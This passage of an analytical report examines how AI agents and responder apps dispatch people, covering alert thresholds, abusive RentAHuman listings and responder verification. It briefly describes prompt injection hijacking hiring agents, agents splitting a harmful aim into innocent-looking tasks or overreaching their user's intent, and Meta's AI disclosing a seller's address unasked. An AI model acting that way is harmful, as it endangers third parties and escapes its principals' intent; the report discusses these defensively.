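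They had good reason to be sceptical, since more than four in five warnings were wrong. This happens even with an accurate model when the condition is rare. Of every 1,000 calls, about seven concerned a cardiac arrest, and the model flagged six of those. It also wrongly flagged 2.6% of the other calls, or about 26, so only six of its 32 warnings were right. If call handlers had obeyed every warning in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests but sent a full emergency response to 1,519 more calls that did not need one, or about 28 unneeded responses for each extra arrest recognised. The tool also gave no reasons for its warnings, according to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, so call handlers had no quick way to tell right warnings from wrong ones.

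The trial no longer shows what AI can do, because current language models are far more capable than a speech model from 2018. But research on live calls lags behind these models. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, found 18 studies published between January 2021 and August 2026. Only two were randomised trials, this one and one about which lower-priority patients should get an ambulance first. Two studies used large language models, both on scenarios or simulated calls, and one of those tested GPT-4o Mini, which is long out of date.

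The Ottawa Hospital is leading a study of an AI tool that addresses one weakness of the Copenhagen tool. It looks for phrases such as "making strange sounds", shows the call handler how likely a cardiac arrest is and explains why. Several Canadian call centres will alternate between periods with and without it, and the researchers will measure CPR and survival as well as recognition. The lead researcher, Christian Vaillancourt, thinks the tool could save 2,000 lives a year across Canada. His forecast is based on early testing. The Copenhagen researchers also had good early results, but they planned their trial around a 10-point improvement in recognition and got less than three points.

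*Survey* (Carey, 2026), which polled 740 emergency communications professionals, found that 42% of American 911 centres were already using, piloting or evaluating AI. This doesn't mean that 42% let AI judge medical emergencies. Respondents thought centres should start by using AI for routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls.

Seattle's fire department has used AI from the Danish company Corti on all medical 911 calls since December 2023, without telling the public or putting the system through the city's surveillance review, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call*. The department never addressed a 2019 memo warning that such AI could be biased by callers' accents, disabilities and race, according to EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026). Experts have called for the department to suspend the system until it completes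 a public evaluation. Some evidence supports the warning about accents. Lee and colleagues describe a later analysis of an AI system's errors in detecting cardiac arrests, which found that language barriers were a common factor in the arrests it missed.

According to Pagnoni and colleagues, the European Resuscitation Council concluded in its 2025 guidelines that AI was not yet ready for routine use in this field. A modern model might well recognise more cardiac arrests than call handlers do. But the Copenhagen trial shows that a hospital or city has to test the model and the call handlers together, because a correct warning doesn't help if the call handler ignores it.

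### Setting a threshold

An operator can choose which calls to send volunteers to by comparing the value of a correct alert with the loss from a false one. Let *p* be the probability that the patient is in a treatable cardiac arrest, *V* the value of sending volunteers if so, and *C* the loss from sending them if not. Sending volunteers is worthwhile when *p* × *V* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C* / (*V* + *C*).

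Here is an example with made-up but plausible numbers:

1. Alerts save one life for every 200 patients whom crews treat for cardiac arrest. HeartRunner's results fit this, but they also fit no benefit at all.
2. The operator would accept 2,000 false alarms to save one life. If each false alarm takes up an hour of volunteers' time in total, that is about a year of full-time work.
3. Patients who are not in cardiac arrest gain nothing from the volunteers.
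4. One false alarm doesn't affect how people respond to the next.

A correct alert is then worth 2,000 / 200 = 10 false alarms, so the threshold is 1 / (10 + 1), or about 9%. In the American data, crews gave cardiac arrest treatment to 50% of patients coded "not breathing at all", 24% of those with the generic code and 2% of those coded as partial choking. Only the first two codes exceed the threshold and should trigger an activation.

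The first assumption is the shakiest, so it is worth varying:

| Lives saved per 1,000 treated arrests | False alarms worth accepting per correct alert | Threshold | Codes that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33% | Only "not breathing at all" |
| 5 | 10 | 9% | All in the earlier table except partial choking |
| 20 | 40 | 2.4% | All in the earlier table except partial choking |

"Not breathing at all" qualifies in every row, while the generic code qualifies only if alerts save more than a very small number of lives. Partial choking never qualifies as a sign of cardiac arrest, but it might still be a good reason to send somebody, since 81 of those 90 patients really were choking. An operator that wants volunteers to treat choking should drop the third assumption and add the value of that help to the calculation.

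The fourth assumption also understates the harm of false alarms, because volunteers who make several wasted trips may start to ignore alerts. Accounting for this would raise the threshold.

Berlin's experience shows why an operator should judge each code separately. In February 2022, the operator there stopped using a code for severe breathing difficulty as a trigger because it caused so many false alarms. For unconscious patients whose breathing was in doubt, call handlers counted breaths before the system alerted anyone. Median monthly activations fell from 810 to 480, while the number of patients volunteers resuscitated each month fell only from 49.5 to 47. So of the 330 activations cut each month, only about 2.5, or less than 1%, had led to a resuscitation.

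Volunteers don't reach every patient in time, so the share in cardiac arrest was higher than that. But even if volunteers had treated only one in five of the arrests, the share would have been about 4%, well below the 9% threshold. The number of registered volunteers was growing, which may have hidden some of the loss, but the comparison is still good evidence that the operator was right to remove the code.

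A dispatching agent can use the same formula only if its probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about one in ten of the cases it gives a 10% chance turn out to be real. Lee and colleagues' review included 11 studies that developed new models, and none of them checked calibration. An operator can check it by recording the agent's estimates and comparing them with what people found, including in a sample of cases where the agent sent nobody.

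The rarity of real emergencies will be a bigger problem for agents than for ambulance services. Suppose an agent phones elderly people every day, and one unanswered call in 1,000 means somebody is in trouble. If the agent were as accurate as the Copenhagen model, only about 3% of its alarms would be real. A simple second check helps a lot, as counting breaths may have done in Berlin. If the agent phones again after ten minutes and reaches nine in ten of the people who are fine, about a quarter of the remaining alarms will be real. The agent should skip this step and call emergency services at once if there is any sign of danger, such as a cry for help on the line.

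### When not to send volunteers

Most operators also have exclusion rules, which prevent an activation however likely a cardiac arrest is. In the survey by Marks and colleagues, only five of the 35 systems had none. The Dutch system has more than 60. The survey lists the rules without the reasons, but most of the reasons are easy to infer:

| Usual exclusion | Main reasons |
|---|---|
| Violence or a possible crime scene | An attacker may still be there, and volunteers have no police training or protection |
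| Suicide | Gas, electricity or a weapon may endanger the volunteer, and the scene can be very distressing |
| Trauma, road accidents and fire | The scene is often dangerous, and CPR and a defibrillator don't stop bleeding |
| Small children | They need a different technique, their hearts more often stop for lack of oxygen, and a child's death is especially hard on volunteers |
| Nursing homes and medical facilities | Staff on site can usually give CPR |
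| Patients in palliative care or with an order not to resuscitate | CPR may go against the patient's wishes |

Operators agree most about violence. At least 26 of the 35 systems exclude crime scenes, but only about half exclude suicides. Berlin excludes hangings but sends volunteers to other possible suicides and to nursing homes. Age limits vary even more. Berlin's limit excludes only newborns under 30 days, whereas the Swedish system excludes everyone under 18.

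Each exclusion also means deliberately sending no alert for some real emergencies, so a broad exclusion needs a better reason than a narrow one. It is hard to see why a healthy 16-year-old who collapses at home should get no volunteers when a 19-year-old would. Some German regions handle emergencies involving children better, by alerting only healthcare professionals.

The rules also work only if the call handler learns about the danger. In Berlin, responders broke off 86 missions because of danger on the way or at the scene, even though the system excludes calls where the call handler can't rule out danger. A dispatching agent may have much less information than a call handler who has spoken to someone at the scene. Its operator should require it to ask about violence, weapons, fire and similar hazards, and to send no one if an answer is missing. The operator should build these rules into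 the software that sends the request, so the agent can't override them when it is confident that a case is urgent.

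## Checking the requester and the task

Responder apps rarely need to check who is asking for help, because the emergency call centre has already done so. The call centre can ask volunteers to do only a few things, such as give CPR or fetch a defibrillator. Anyone who wanted to send strangers to a neighbour's door would have to lie convincingly to a trained call handler, who would also send an ambulance.

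An open marketplace removes these protections. A name and an email address are enough to register an agent on RentAHuman, and nobody has to speak to a person at the destination. If an agent posts the task by itself, the worker may be the first human to read it. Somebody, such as the marketplace or the agent's operator, therefore has to check who is asking, why, and who else the task will affect.

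### Abusive listings on RentAHuman

Mehta and Deshkumar provide the best evidence of what people request when nobody checks. Their sample of 303 listings dates from February, less than three weeks after the site opened.

They first used account identifiers to work out how each listing had reached the platform. RentAHuman sets the prefix of each identifier according to how the account logs in, so requesters can't choose it. The prefixes showed that 204 listings came from a web browser, 52 through the API and 47 through MCP. The API and MCP are programmatic channels, which software can use directly, and they accounted for 99 listings (33%). Workers couldn't tell which listings these were, because the platform labelled all 99 as posted by a human.

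Two researchers then read every listing separately and marked it as abusive or not. They disagreed about 24 and settled these by discussion, treating a listing as harmless if they still couldn't agree. They sorted the abusive ones into six classes:

| Class | Listings | What the requester wanted | Median pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | Facts about a place, an organisation or a person | $10 |
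| Account fraud | 8 | New accounts, often in bulk, for someone else to use | $13 |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | Paid follows and comments | $1 |
| Referral fraud | 5 | Sign-ups at financial sites through referral links | $4 |
| Impersonation | 4 | Someone to pose as another person at work | $60 an hour |
| Getting round login checks | 1 | Help with one-time passcodes | $60 |

Workers applied for these tasks. The listing about passcodes drew 79 applications, and one of the listings for new accounts drew 87. Some applicants may not have realised what they were applying for, but a marketplace still can't rely on workers to reject bad tasks.

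Mehta and Deshkumar also wrote seven simple screening rules to see what basic moderation would have caught. The rules checked for signs such as shared passwords, a request to continue the conversation on another messaging service, or many openings at low pay. Together, the rules flagged 52 listings (17%), of which the researchers counted 51 as abusive and one as a false positive. RentAHuman seemed to have no such filter at the time. It left up listings that openly sought a hundred new accounts, and several problematic listings carried its "certified" badge.

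### Problems with the figures

The number of abusive listings is unclear. The six classes add up to 35, and two listings appear in two classes, yet the rules supposedly caught 51. Mehta and Deshkumar write that the rules caught every listing they had labelled as abusive, so 35 and 51 can't both be the total.

The rule about many places at low pay probably caused much of the gap. The paper credits it with catching 34 abusive listings, but at most 30 of the 35 in the table offered more than one place. If 35 is the right total, at least 17 of the 52 flagged listings, about a third, were false positives, rather than just one.

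The test of the rules was also too easy. The researchers wrote the rules after labelling the listings, then tried them on the same listings. People who have just read the abusive listings will naturally write rules that fit them, though the researchers argue that labelling first prevents circularity. They also relabelled two borderline listings as abusive after a rule flagged them and they looked again, and they left obvious spam out of the count of false positives. A fair test would use new listings, ideally from requesters who know about the rules. Such requesters could reword a listing or split a large one into several small ones, as Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge.

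Several less important figures are wrong too. The researchers report a kappa of 0.86 for their first round of labelling. Kappa measures how much two people agree beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect agreement. With 24 disagreements in 303 listings, it can't be higher than about 0.84. If 17% of listings were abusive, it would be about 0.72, which is still decent agreement. The paper gives the total number of applications as 50,953 in one place and 29,953 in another. The claim that abuse costs a median of $25 per worker uses the median for all listings, including the harmless ones.

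Mehta and Deshkumar's definition of abuse matters more than any of these errors. Seven of the 12 reconnaissance listings paid people to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours. Another paid someone to bring a cold drink to a man outside a venue in Barcelona. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) reproduces the text of that listing, which shows that the agent was ordering the drink for its own user. Mehta and Deshkumar included such tasks because an attacker could use the same method to learn about a building or get close to a person. That is a reasonable warning about how the marketplace could be misused, but nothing suggests that these requesters meant harm. Without these eight listings, the six classes contain 27 listings, or about 9% of the sample.

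One reconnaissance listing does look worrying. The requester wanted a worker to find a named person in San Francisco and contact them in person, and asked for skill in investigating people through public sources.

The study is also better evidence about online fraud than about sending people to places, because requesters allowed remote work in 92% of the listings and most of the abusive tasks needed only a phone or a computer. Freelance sites had abusive tasks long before AI agents could hire anyone. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found abuse in about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, so RentAHuman may not have been unusually bad.

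People can also use the programmatic channels, but the researchers found signs of automation. One MCP account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds. Another requester told workers to send their results to a web address that works only on the computer running the requester's own software. This is good evidence that software posted the listings, but a human may have decided what they contained.

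The timing could also make the sample unrepresentative. Requesters posted 57% of the listings between 5 and 9 February, when many people were trying out a new site. After that, the share of listings from programmatic channels fell to 24%.

### Later safeguards

Nobody seems to have repeated the study on later listings. In the closest later work, YeckehZaare studied the May listings and measured how much proof requesters wanted from workers, but did not look for abuse.

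It is hard to tell what safeguards RentAHuman has added. On its homepage in December, the platform invited customers to "post anything" and advised them to check the verification on a worker's profile, but it mentioned no check on customers. The homepage is an advertisement, though, and the platform may well have rules and filters that it doesn't describe there.

The platform can block people automatically. In a JURIST commentary, a lawyer describes trying to register as a worker from Iran and learning during registration that bounties were not available there. Card payments also let the platform trace who paid for a task, but they don't show why the task was requested.

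Older marketplaces publish stricter rules. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online tasks, bans phishing, collecting personal information, generating referral traffic and contacting third parties who haven't asked for it in its *Acceptable Use Policy*. According to its *Important updates on MTurk marketplace integrity, Worker identity and Requester tools*, several complaints about the same task or requester lead to a faster review, and the site suspends requesters after more than one violation. Taskrabbit's *Community Standards Policy* forbids tasks that break the law or create an unreasonable risk to others. That standard is the most useful one for physical tasks because it protects people who don't use the marketplace.

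Toloka, a marketplace for labelling data, reviews every new project before work starts, according to its *Guidelines for posting compliant tasks*. If a project breaks the guidelines, the reviewers tell the requester how to fix it. For physical tasks, this is much better than waiting for complaints, because a worker may already have gone to the address by the time somebody complains. The rules are not evidence of how well any of these companies enforce them.

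### The Citizen app's search for the wrong man

Screening for fraud would not have prevented one of the worst known errors by an app that directs the public. In May 2021, a wildfire burned 1,158 acres in Pacific Palisades, a part of Los Angeles. Citizen, an app that alerts people to nearby crimes and emergencies, sent its users a photo of a man it wrongly suspected of arson and offered $30,000 for information leading to his arrest.

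The search began with a tip that someone had started the fire on purpose. Citizen's chief executive saw the fire as a huge opportunity for the company and pressed employees to find the culprit, according to leaked internal chats that Motherboard published and Gizmodo Australia summarised. More than 860,000 users received the photo. Comments on the app included "let's hunt this guy down", and a resident who saw the photo shared it with a neighbourhood Facebook group, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Citizen app sets off manhunt for Palisades wildfire arson suspect* (2021).

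Citizen left the photo and the reward up for 15 hours, and mistaken tips flooded the police, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram, which cites the New York Times. The Star-Telegram also cites a Los Angeles Times report that the authorities had already spoken to the man and cleared him. New University's *Arson Suspect Arrested in Pacific Palisades Fire* (2021) instead reports that police detained him because of the posts on the app and later released him. Prosecutors charged another man with two counts of arson.

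Citizen admitted in a statement that it had acted "without formal coordination with the appropriate agencies" (quoted in SF Times' *California Man Mistakenly Labeled as Suspect in Starting Wildfire by Crime App*). If the police had already cleared the man, one phone call would have been enough to stop the search.

Human approval alone was no protection, because the person with the most authority wanted the search. He put up the reward himself, according to Gizmodo's *Citizen CEO Personally Put Up the Bounty for Man Falsely Accused*. Approval has to come from someone who has no stake in the task and, if the task involves a criminal suspect, from the police. It also has to come before anything is sent out, because while an operator can cancel a job given to one worker, Citizen couldn't recall a photo that its users had already shared elsewhere.

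### Splitting a harmful aim into harmless tasks

Checking each task separately can also fail because a requester can divide a harmful plan into tasks that look innocent. JURIST's commentary gives the example of someone who wants to learn another person's daily routine. An agent could hire several workers to note one ordinary fact each, at different places and times. None of them would know they were helping to watch somebody, and only the agent and its user would see the combined result.

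Krook makes the same argument about more serious crimes. In criminal law, an "innocent agent" is a person who unknowingly carries out part of someone else's crime. Neither author gives a real case in which an AI agent did this. But agents routinely break large goals into small steps, so a user with a harmful aim would not have to explain how to achieve it.

A worker can't solve this by being careful. Suppose one in 10,000 requests to photograph the front of a building is part of a harmful plan, and the rest come from estate agents, delivery firms and the like. If the harmful request has the same wording and pay as the rest, the worker has no reason to think it is riskier. Refusing all such jobs would mean turning down 9,999 harmless ones to avoid one harmful one, which somebody else would probably accept anyway.

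The marketplace can see more than the worker can. Mehta and Deshkumar used a basic text comparison to find 55 groups of near-identical titles, and used account identifiers to link three display names to a single account. A marketplace could similarly look for several tasks that concern the same person or address, which would catch careless requesters. But other requesters could spread their tasks over several accounts or marketplaces, and if the listings give only addresses, the marketplace can't tell that the same person goes to a flat, an office and a gym.

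The agent has the whole plan, so the most useful check happens before it posts anything. Its operator can require it to record the overall aim alongside every task, and have a person or a separate AI model read the aim and the tasks together. This won't stop a malicious operator. The main protections then are the AI model's refusals, which users can sometimes get round, and the marketplace's checks.

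But a review of the whole plan would help with two problems that don't involve a malicious operator:

- **An agent may go further than its user intended.** Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to make a lot of money, and an agent that responds by hiring people to set up an illegal pyramid scheme.
- **An outsider may hijack the agent.** In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads. Mehta and Deshkumar saw no sign of this in their data, but any agent that can hire people through MCP is exposed to it.

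In both cases the requester may have a verified identity and a clean record, so checking who they are would reveal nothing.

### What to check before offering a task

The marketplace should know which person or company is behind each account, even if workers see only a business name. It should also tell workers whether a listing came through a browser, the API or MCP. It can get this from its own login records, which are more reliable than a label set to "human" on almost every listing.

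Workers need this information before they accept. According to Futurism's *Boss Moves*, the WIRED reporter hesitated over the flower delivery because he found out only after getting the job that it was a marketing stunt for an AI startup. The stunt was harmless, but he probably would not have applied if the listing had named the company and the reason for the delivery.

Every listing should therefore include a short statement of purpose. Dishonest requesters will lie in it, but workers can compare the statement with what they find when they arrive, and a false one gives the marketplace a clear reason to suspend the account.

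The requester should also say who else the task will affect and whether those people have agreed to it. *Meta AI Shares Seller’s Address* (Kinchlow, 2026) reports that in September 2026, Meta's AI gave a buyer the pickup address of a man selling something on Facebook Marketplace and arranged the deal, and the buyer turned up unexpectedly at the seller's home. There was nothing wrong with buying the item, but the AI should have asked the seller before sharing his address and arranging the deal.

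A human should approve any task aimed at a named person or a private address, unless the person concerned has already agreed. The man in Barcelona could have confirmed his own drink order with one tap. The request to find someone in San Francisco should have gone to a reviewer, who would need to see the overall aim, any related tasks and the exact instructions for the worker. If the requester can't explain why the person would want to be found, the reviewer should reject the task.

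This would take little work at RentAHuman's present size. In the February sample, at most 25 of the 303 listings required someone to go to a particular place. If reviewers had also read all 52 listings that the screening rules flagged, they would have read at most 77 in two weeks, or five or six a day. A much larger marketplace would need more reviewers and would have to make sure they kept reading carefully, since people who approve nearly everything tend to stop checking.

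Some tasks are too urgent to wait for a reviewer. An agent that phones elderly people every day may need to send someone within minutes when one of them doesn't answer. Its operator can get approval in advance by asking each person at sign-up whom the agent may send to their home and in what circumstances. Many would probably name a neighbour or a relative before a paid stranger. If the agent can't reach anyone on the list, it should call the emergency services, who can decide whether to enter the home.

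## Verifying the responder

RentAHuman advises customers to look for verification on a worker's profile, but a "verified" badge can mean many things. The operator may have checked a passport, a training certificate or only an email address. Verification means checking that a responder is who they say they are and holds the qualification they claim. An operator that does this properly has to answer five separate questions:

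1. Is this a real person who has given their own name?
2. Is their qualification genuine?
3. Is it current?
4. Does it fit this task?
5. Is the person who passed the checks the one holding the phone now?

A responder can pass some of these checks and fail others. A nurse who signs up with her own passport and a genuine licence may not have practised CPR for six years. She may have practised last month but have no authority to give a particular drug in a stranger's home. Or she may meet every requirement but have lent her phone to her brother. GoodSAM's *Frequently asked questions* explain to volunteers that a passport or driving licence proves who someone is, but not that they have learned CPR.

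Even five good answers don't show that a responder means no harm. Neil White, a manager at East Midlands Ambulance Service, told Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2018 that this was the hardest part of bringing GoodSAM into the National Health Service. The health service checks the references and criminal records of anyone who provides patient care, but an app that recruits volunteers from the public largely has to trust them. Criminal record checks would help, but they only reveal past convictions.

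### What responder apps check

Responder apps enforce different requirements. According to The Local's *What is the Hjerteløber scheme?* (2026), volunteers in the Danish system must be over 18 and able to do CPR, but they don't have to prove that they can do it. TrygFonden, the foundation that runs the scheme, only recommends a first aid course. The *Knowledge hub* of Heartrunner, the Swedish company that supplies the software, calls this "an active decision" in both Denmark and Sweden. Heartrunner can add certificate uploads and identity checks for operators that want them.

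PulsePoint also accepts volunteers' word about their training, but it limits where it sends them. Anyone who attests to CPR training can become a "Public CPR Responder" and get alerts for cardiac arrests in places such as shops, gyms and restaurants. For private homes, PulsePoint alerts two other groups, whose accounts a local agency such as the fire department manages:

- **Registered CPR Responders** are people with medical or rescue training whom the agency has invited. They include retired firefighters, health workers and security staff in residential buildings.
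- **Professional Responders** are mostly firefighters, paramedics and police officers.

These tiers keep unvetted people out of strangers' homes. But most cardiac arrests happen at home, so the tiers also exclude public responders, usually the largest group, from most cases.

GoodSAM checks identity more strictly than training. Volunteers use the camera in the registration form to photograph an identity document and themselves. A "Verifying Organisation", such as an ambulance service or a first aid charity, then reviews the application and decides which proof of competence to accept. It can ask for a professional registration number with supporting evidence or a current first aid certificate, or it can accept the volunteer's own declaration, even from someone who has only trained online. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, in 2018 GoodSAM admitted only health professionals and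 first aiders trained and assessed by an accredited provider, so its rules now allow organisations to be more lenient.

The app Region of Lifesavers (Region der Lebensretter in German) is strict about training. Its regional managers check scans of certificates that volunteers upload when they register, according to a recruitment flyer (Region der Lebensretter, 2026). *Information zur Einführung und Registrierung in der Ersthelfer-App „Region der Lebensretter“* (ZRF Bayerischer Untermain, 2026) gives more detailed rules for a new region around Aschaffenburg in Bavaria. Health workers must keep renewing their certification in life support. Firefighters, police officers and soldiers without a medical qualification can join if they have taken first aid training and a separate course in basic life support, with a refresher every year.

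In that region, each partner organisation also appoints administrators who approve its own people. This is a better check than looking at a scan, because a hospital's administrator can confirm that an applicant still works there, what their job is and perhaps what they look like. But it doesn't cover people outside the partner organisations, who can register under "other".

St John WA, the ambulance service in Western Australia, can check some qualifications in its own records. Volunteers need an accredited first aid course from the past three years, or proof that they work in an emergency service or a registered health profession. According to its *First Responder app* page, St John WA immediately approves anyone who took the course with St John. Others wait about two working days while staff check their documents. The app then gives each volunteer a level, which determines the kinds of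 incident they can attend.

### Keeping skills current and matching them to the task

A certificate that was valid at registration may have expired by the time an alert comes, so GoodSAM records when certificates expire. To renew, volunteers have to send their identity document, a new photo and evidence of their training, and the Verifying Organisation reviews them again.

Rules about regular training are harder to enforce. Region of Lifesavers requires it, but when Ganter and colleagues surveyed its responders in Freiburg, 26 of 190 (13.7%) reported having no regular CPR training. All of them had passed the app's entry checks. An operator can reduce this problem by storing an expiry date for each qualification and automatically stopping alerts when the date passes.

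Highly qualified responders may also lack the right qualification for the task. Ganter and colleagues point out that doctors usually work in hospitals or surgeries and may not be used to emergencies elsewhere. GoodSAM similarly warns that a job title or work pass doesn't by itself show that someone is competent in CPR. A dispatching agent should therefore base its check on the task. If the task involves lifting a patient, the agent needs to know whether the worker has learned to do that safely, which a badge that says only "healthcare professional" doesn't show.

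A certificate also cannot show whether someone is fit to help on a given day. GoodSAM tells volunteers to decline an alert if they are working, are caring for someone or have drunk alcohol. It has to rely on their honesty, so declining should be easy and carry no penalty. That is much harder on a marketplace, where a worker who drops out loses the fee.

### Fake certificates at a hospital

In May 2007, an instructor at the University of California, Irvine Medical Center noticed that an employee's old CPR card looked unusual. The hospital then checked the cards of all 2,000 employees with CPR certification and found 22 fakes, according to *Fake CPR certificates show need to check credentials for more than MDs* (2007). The hospital removed those employees from patient care and began disciplinary action, but nobody faced criminal charges.

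The employees had little reason to cheat, because the hospital offered the course free during working hours and it took less than a day. They admitted to falsifying the cards, and the hospital treated the fakes as a single incident because it found connections between the employees. If people will fake a certificate to avoid a free course, some will surely fake one to get paid work.

The 22 fakes made up 1.1% of the cards, but the true share may have been higher. Investigators looked for poor printing and unfamiliar training providers, so they would have missed a good forgery. Image-editing software and AI have since made good forgeries much easier to produce. A scan of a certificate is therefore fairly weak evidence unless the issuing organisation confirms it.

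The hospital considered doing this but hesitated because many course providers had no searchable database, so their staff would have had to look for each name on paper sign-in sheets. It thought about requiring employees to take its own course instead, so that it could easily verify their certificates. St John WA gets the same benefit when it approves people it has trained.

After some of its London drivers submitted forged insurance documents, Uber set up a system through which insurers send the documents straight to the company, so they never pass through the drivers' hands. This exposed frauds that Uber had previously missed, according to Westminster Magistrates' Court's *Uber London Limited v Transport for London* (2020). Uber also began having staff review every document at least four times, but several reviewers may all be fooled by the same convincing forgery.

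A dispatching agent could do much of this clerical work, such as looking up nurses in a professional register and emailing course providers about certificates. The operator should have it run these checks when people sign up, because there will be no time once a task is urgent. If a provider doesn't reply, the agent should treat the qualification as unconfirmed and offer the person only tasks that don't need it.

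### Borrowed Uber accounts

Genuine documents don't help if someone else uses the account. Between August 2018 and January 2019, 24 people fraudulently used Uber driver accounts in London for 14,788 trips, according to the court's judgment. That averages more than 600 trips each, so they were clearly driving as a regular job.

Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport regulator, reported in *Uber London Limited found to be not fit and proper* (2019) that a change to Uber's systems had let unauthorised drivers upload their own photos to other drivers' accounts. Even a passenger who compared the driver with the photo in the app would therefore have seen a match. None of the trips were insured, and TfL had already revoked the licence of one of the drivers. Another fault let drivers whom Uber had dismissed or suspended open new accounts.

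Uber was slow to understand the problem. It discovered the first case in 2018, when a man's photo appeared on a woman's profile, and dismissed the driver. Its engineers changed the software and thought they had fixed the fault. They hadn't realised that it affected two versions of the app, so the audit that followed was too narrow and missed 13 drivers. Uber needed four audits to identify all 24 cases, and its London board didn't hear about the fraud until March 2019.

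Passengers' complaints were of limited use. An Uber manager told the court that 97% to 98% of complaints about the wrong driver turned out to be mistakes. To catch the real cases, the app could ask the driver for a new photo as soon as a complaint arrives. Staff would then need to investigate only the drivers who fail the photo check.

In November 2019, TfL refused to renew Uber's licence, but the company could keep operating while it appealed. The court granted Uber an 18-month licence in September 2020. The judge found that Uber had mishandled the fraud but had not tried to hide it, and that it had since fixed the weaknesses. Uber still had to pay TfL's legal costs of £374,770.

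While the appeal was pending, Uber began asking British drivers to take selfies at random times when they logged on, as TaxiPoint's *Uber introduces ’selfie’ facial recognition check at random times for UK drivers* (2020) reports. Software or a human reviewer compares each selfie with the driver's profile photo, which Uber has checked against the driver's licence. This is a good way to find out who is holding the phone, but only if the profile photo shows the approved driver. The people who borrowed accounts in 2018 had replaced the profile photos with their own, so their selfies would have matched. An operator should lock the profile photo and compare any new one with the original identity document.

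These frauds probably matter more for paid marketplaces than for responder apps, since volunteers earn nothing by lending an account. On a marketplace, someone who can't pass the checks can pay to use the account of someone who has. The operator of a dispatching agent should also suspend an account while it investigates suspected fraud. Until September 2018, Uber let drivers keep working during investigations into forged documents.

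The person who opens the door also needs a way to check who the responder is. PulsePoint gives Professional Responders a digital identity badge for each incident, which they can show on their phones. Registered CPR Responders don't get one, even though PulsePoint also alerts them to emergencies in private homes. In a cardiac arrest, relatives will usually let in anyone who offers to help, and they are right to do so. For a booked visit there is time to check identity, and an agent can send the resident the visitor's name and photo beforehand.

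### The case for lay responders

Operators disagree most about whether to admit lay responders, meaning people whose jobs don't involve healthcare or emergencies.

The first reason to admit responders who aren't medical professionals is that the work takes little training. Most adults can learn to give chest compressions in an afternoon, using a defibrillator takes no training, and a call handler can coach whoever is at the scene by phone. If the operator turns away a shop assistant who lives next door, the patient may have nobody to help them until the ambulance arrives.

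*Fachempfehlung zu Smartphone-basierten Ersthelferalarmierungssystemen aus Sicht der Leitstellen* (2024), published by the German motoring club foundation ADAC Stiftung and the dispatch centre association Fachverband Leitstellen, prioritises the availability of responders over the highest possible qualification. It recommends that volunteers know the basics of life-saving first aid and that the app let them store proof of any further training. Volunteers should also be able to opt out of certain emergencies, such as those involving infants.

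Open entry also attracts mostly trained people, even though its rules are loose. In a December 2025 survey of 11,241 Danish volunteers, 96% had taken at least one first aid course and 25% had taken ten or more, according to TrygFonden's *Hjerteløbertal for årets første halvår* (2026). Among Danish adults in general, 81% had taken a course. Forty percent of the volunteers had given CPR after an alert.

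An earlier survey found similar results, but also that many volunteers' training was out of date. Grabmayr, Andelius and colleagues (2022), in *Contemporary levels of cardiopulmonary resuscitation training in Denmark*, surveyed all 21,523 volunteers in the Capital Region in November 2018, and 36% gave usable answers. Of these, 99.2% had received some CPR training, but this could mean a video or instruction from a friend. According to registration data, 77% of those who answered had trained in the two years before signing up, compared with 65% of those who didn't answer, or about 69% of all volunteers. European and American guidelines recommend retraining every one to two years, so roughly three in ten volunteers were overdue when they joined.

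These figures allow an estimate of how much farther away the nearest volunteer would be under stricter rules. If volunteers are spread evenly, that distance grows with the square root of the factor by which their number falls. Requiring training within the past two years would have excluded about 31% of the volunteers and made the nearest one about 20% farther away. About a quarter had registered as health professionals, and admitting only that group would have roughly doubled the distance. The effect of requiring recent training is likely to shrink over time, because many of the people it excludes could take a course.

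Strict rules would do the most damage where volunteers are scarce. Denmark had 61,540 active volunteers in June 2026, but only 18 were on the island of Læsø. The system was activated there three times in the first half of the year, and no volunteer accepted.

Sending several volunteers makes up for weak checks on training where volunteers are plentiful. The Danish system alerts the 20 nearest volunteers within five kilometres, and at least two accepted in 99% of activations. If 4% of volunteers have never taken a course, the chance that two picked at random both lack one is about one in 600.

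Sending more volunteers doesn't protect against dishonesty in the same way. If one volunteer in 10,000 would steal from a patient, sending eight instead of one makes it about eight times as likely that a thief will come, although the others may deter the thief. In a private home, the patient is unconscious and relatives are distracted, so the risk of theft is a weakness of open entry, even though the Danish trial reported no safety concerns.

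Critics of lay responders usually question their competence. Ganter and colleagues cite research in which health professionals handled cardiac arrests better than bystanders did. But that comparison matters only if a professional is close enough to come. When a professional and a lay responder are both nearby, the operator can alert both.

For cardiac arrest, an operator should be lenient about training certificates but stricter about identity. Nearly every adult has an identity document, so requiring one should exclude few volunteers. People are also less likely to steal if the operator knows who they are. GoodSAM already allows this combination, and Denmark could add an identity check without tightening its training requirements.

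### Choosing checks for a dispatching agent

The argument for lay responders doesn't apply to most paid tasks, which are less urgent and often have no ambulance crew as backup. Before a routine visit to an elderly man, for example, the agent can wait a day for references.

The time available also determines when to check who is holding the phone. A selfie check that fails in bad light could delay help for a cardiac arrest by a minute, so the operator of a responder app should ask for selfies at random times between emergencies. For a booked visit, the agent should ask for one just before giving the worker the address.

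An agent should also receive the result of each check separately, with its date and the name of whoever carried it out. It can't match a worker to a task if all it gets from the marketplace is the word "verified". The following checks would be reasonable starting points:

| Task | Main risk | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing a public defibrillator to someone waiting outside | It arrives late or not at all | Age and a working phone number |
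| Giving CPR in a public place | Poor technique | Age, name and the volunteer's own statement that they can do CPR |
| Giving CPR in a private home | Theft or abuse, with few witnesses | Identity document and live photo at sign-up, random selfies later, and the volunteer's own statement that they can do CPR |
| Making a booked visit to a private home | Theft or abuse, with no emergency to justify the risk | Identity document, references, a criminal record check where the law allows it, and a selfie just before the worker gets the address |
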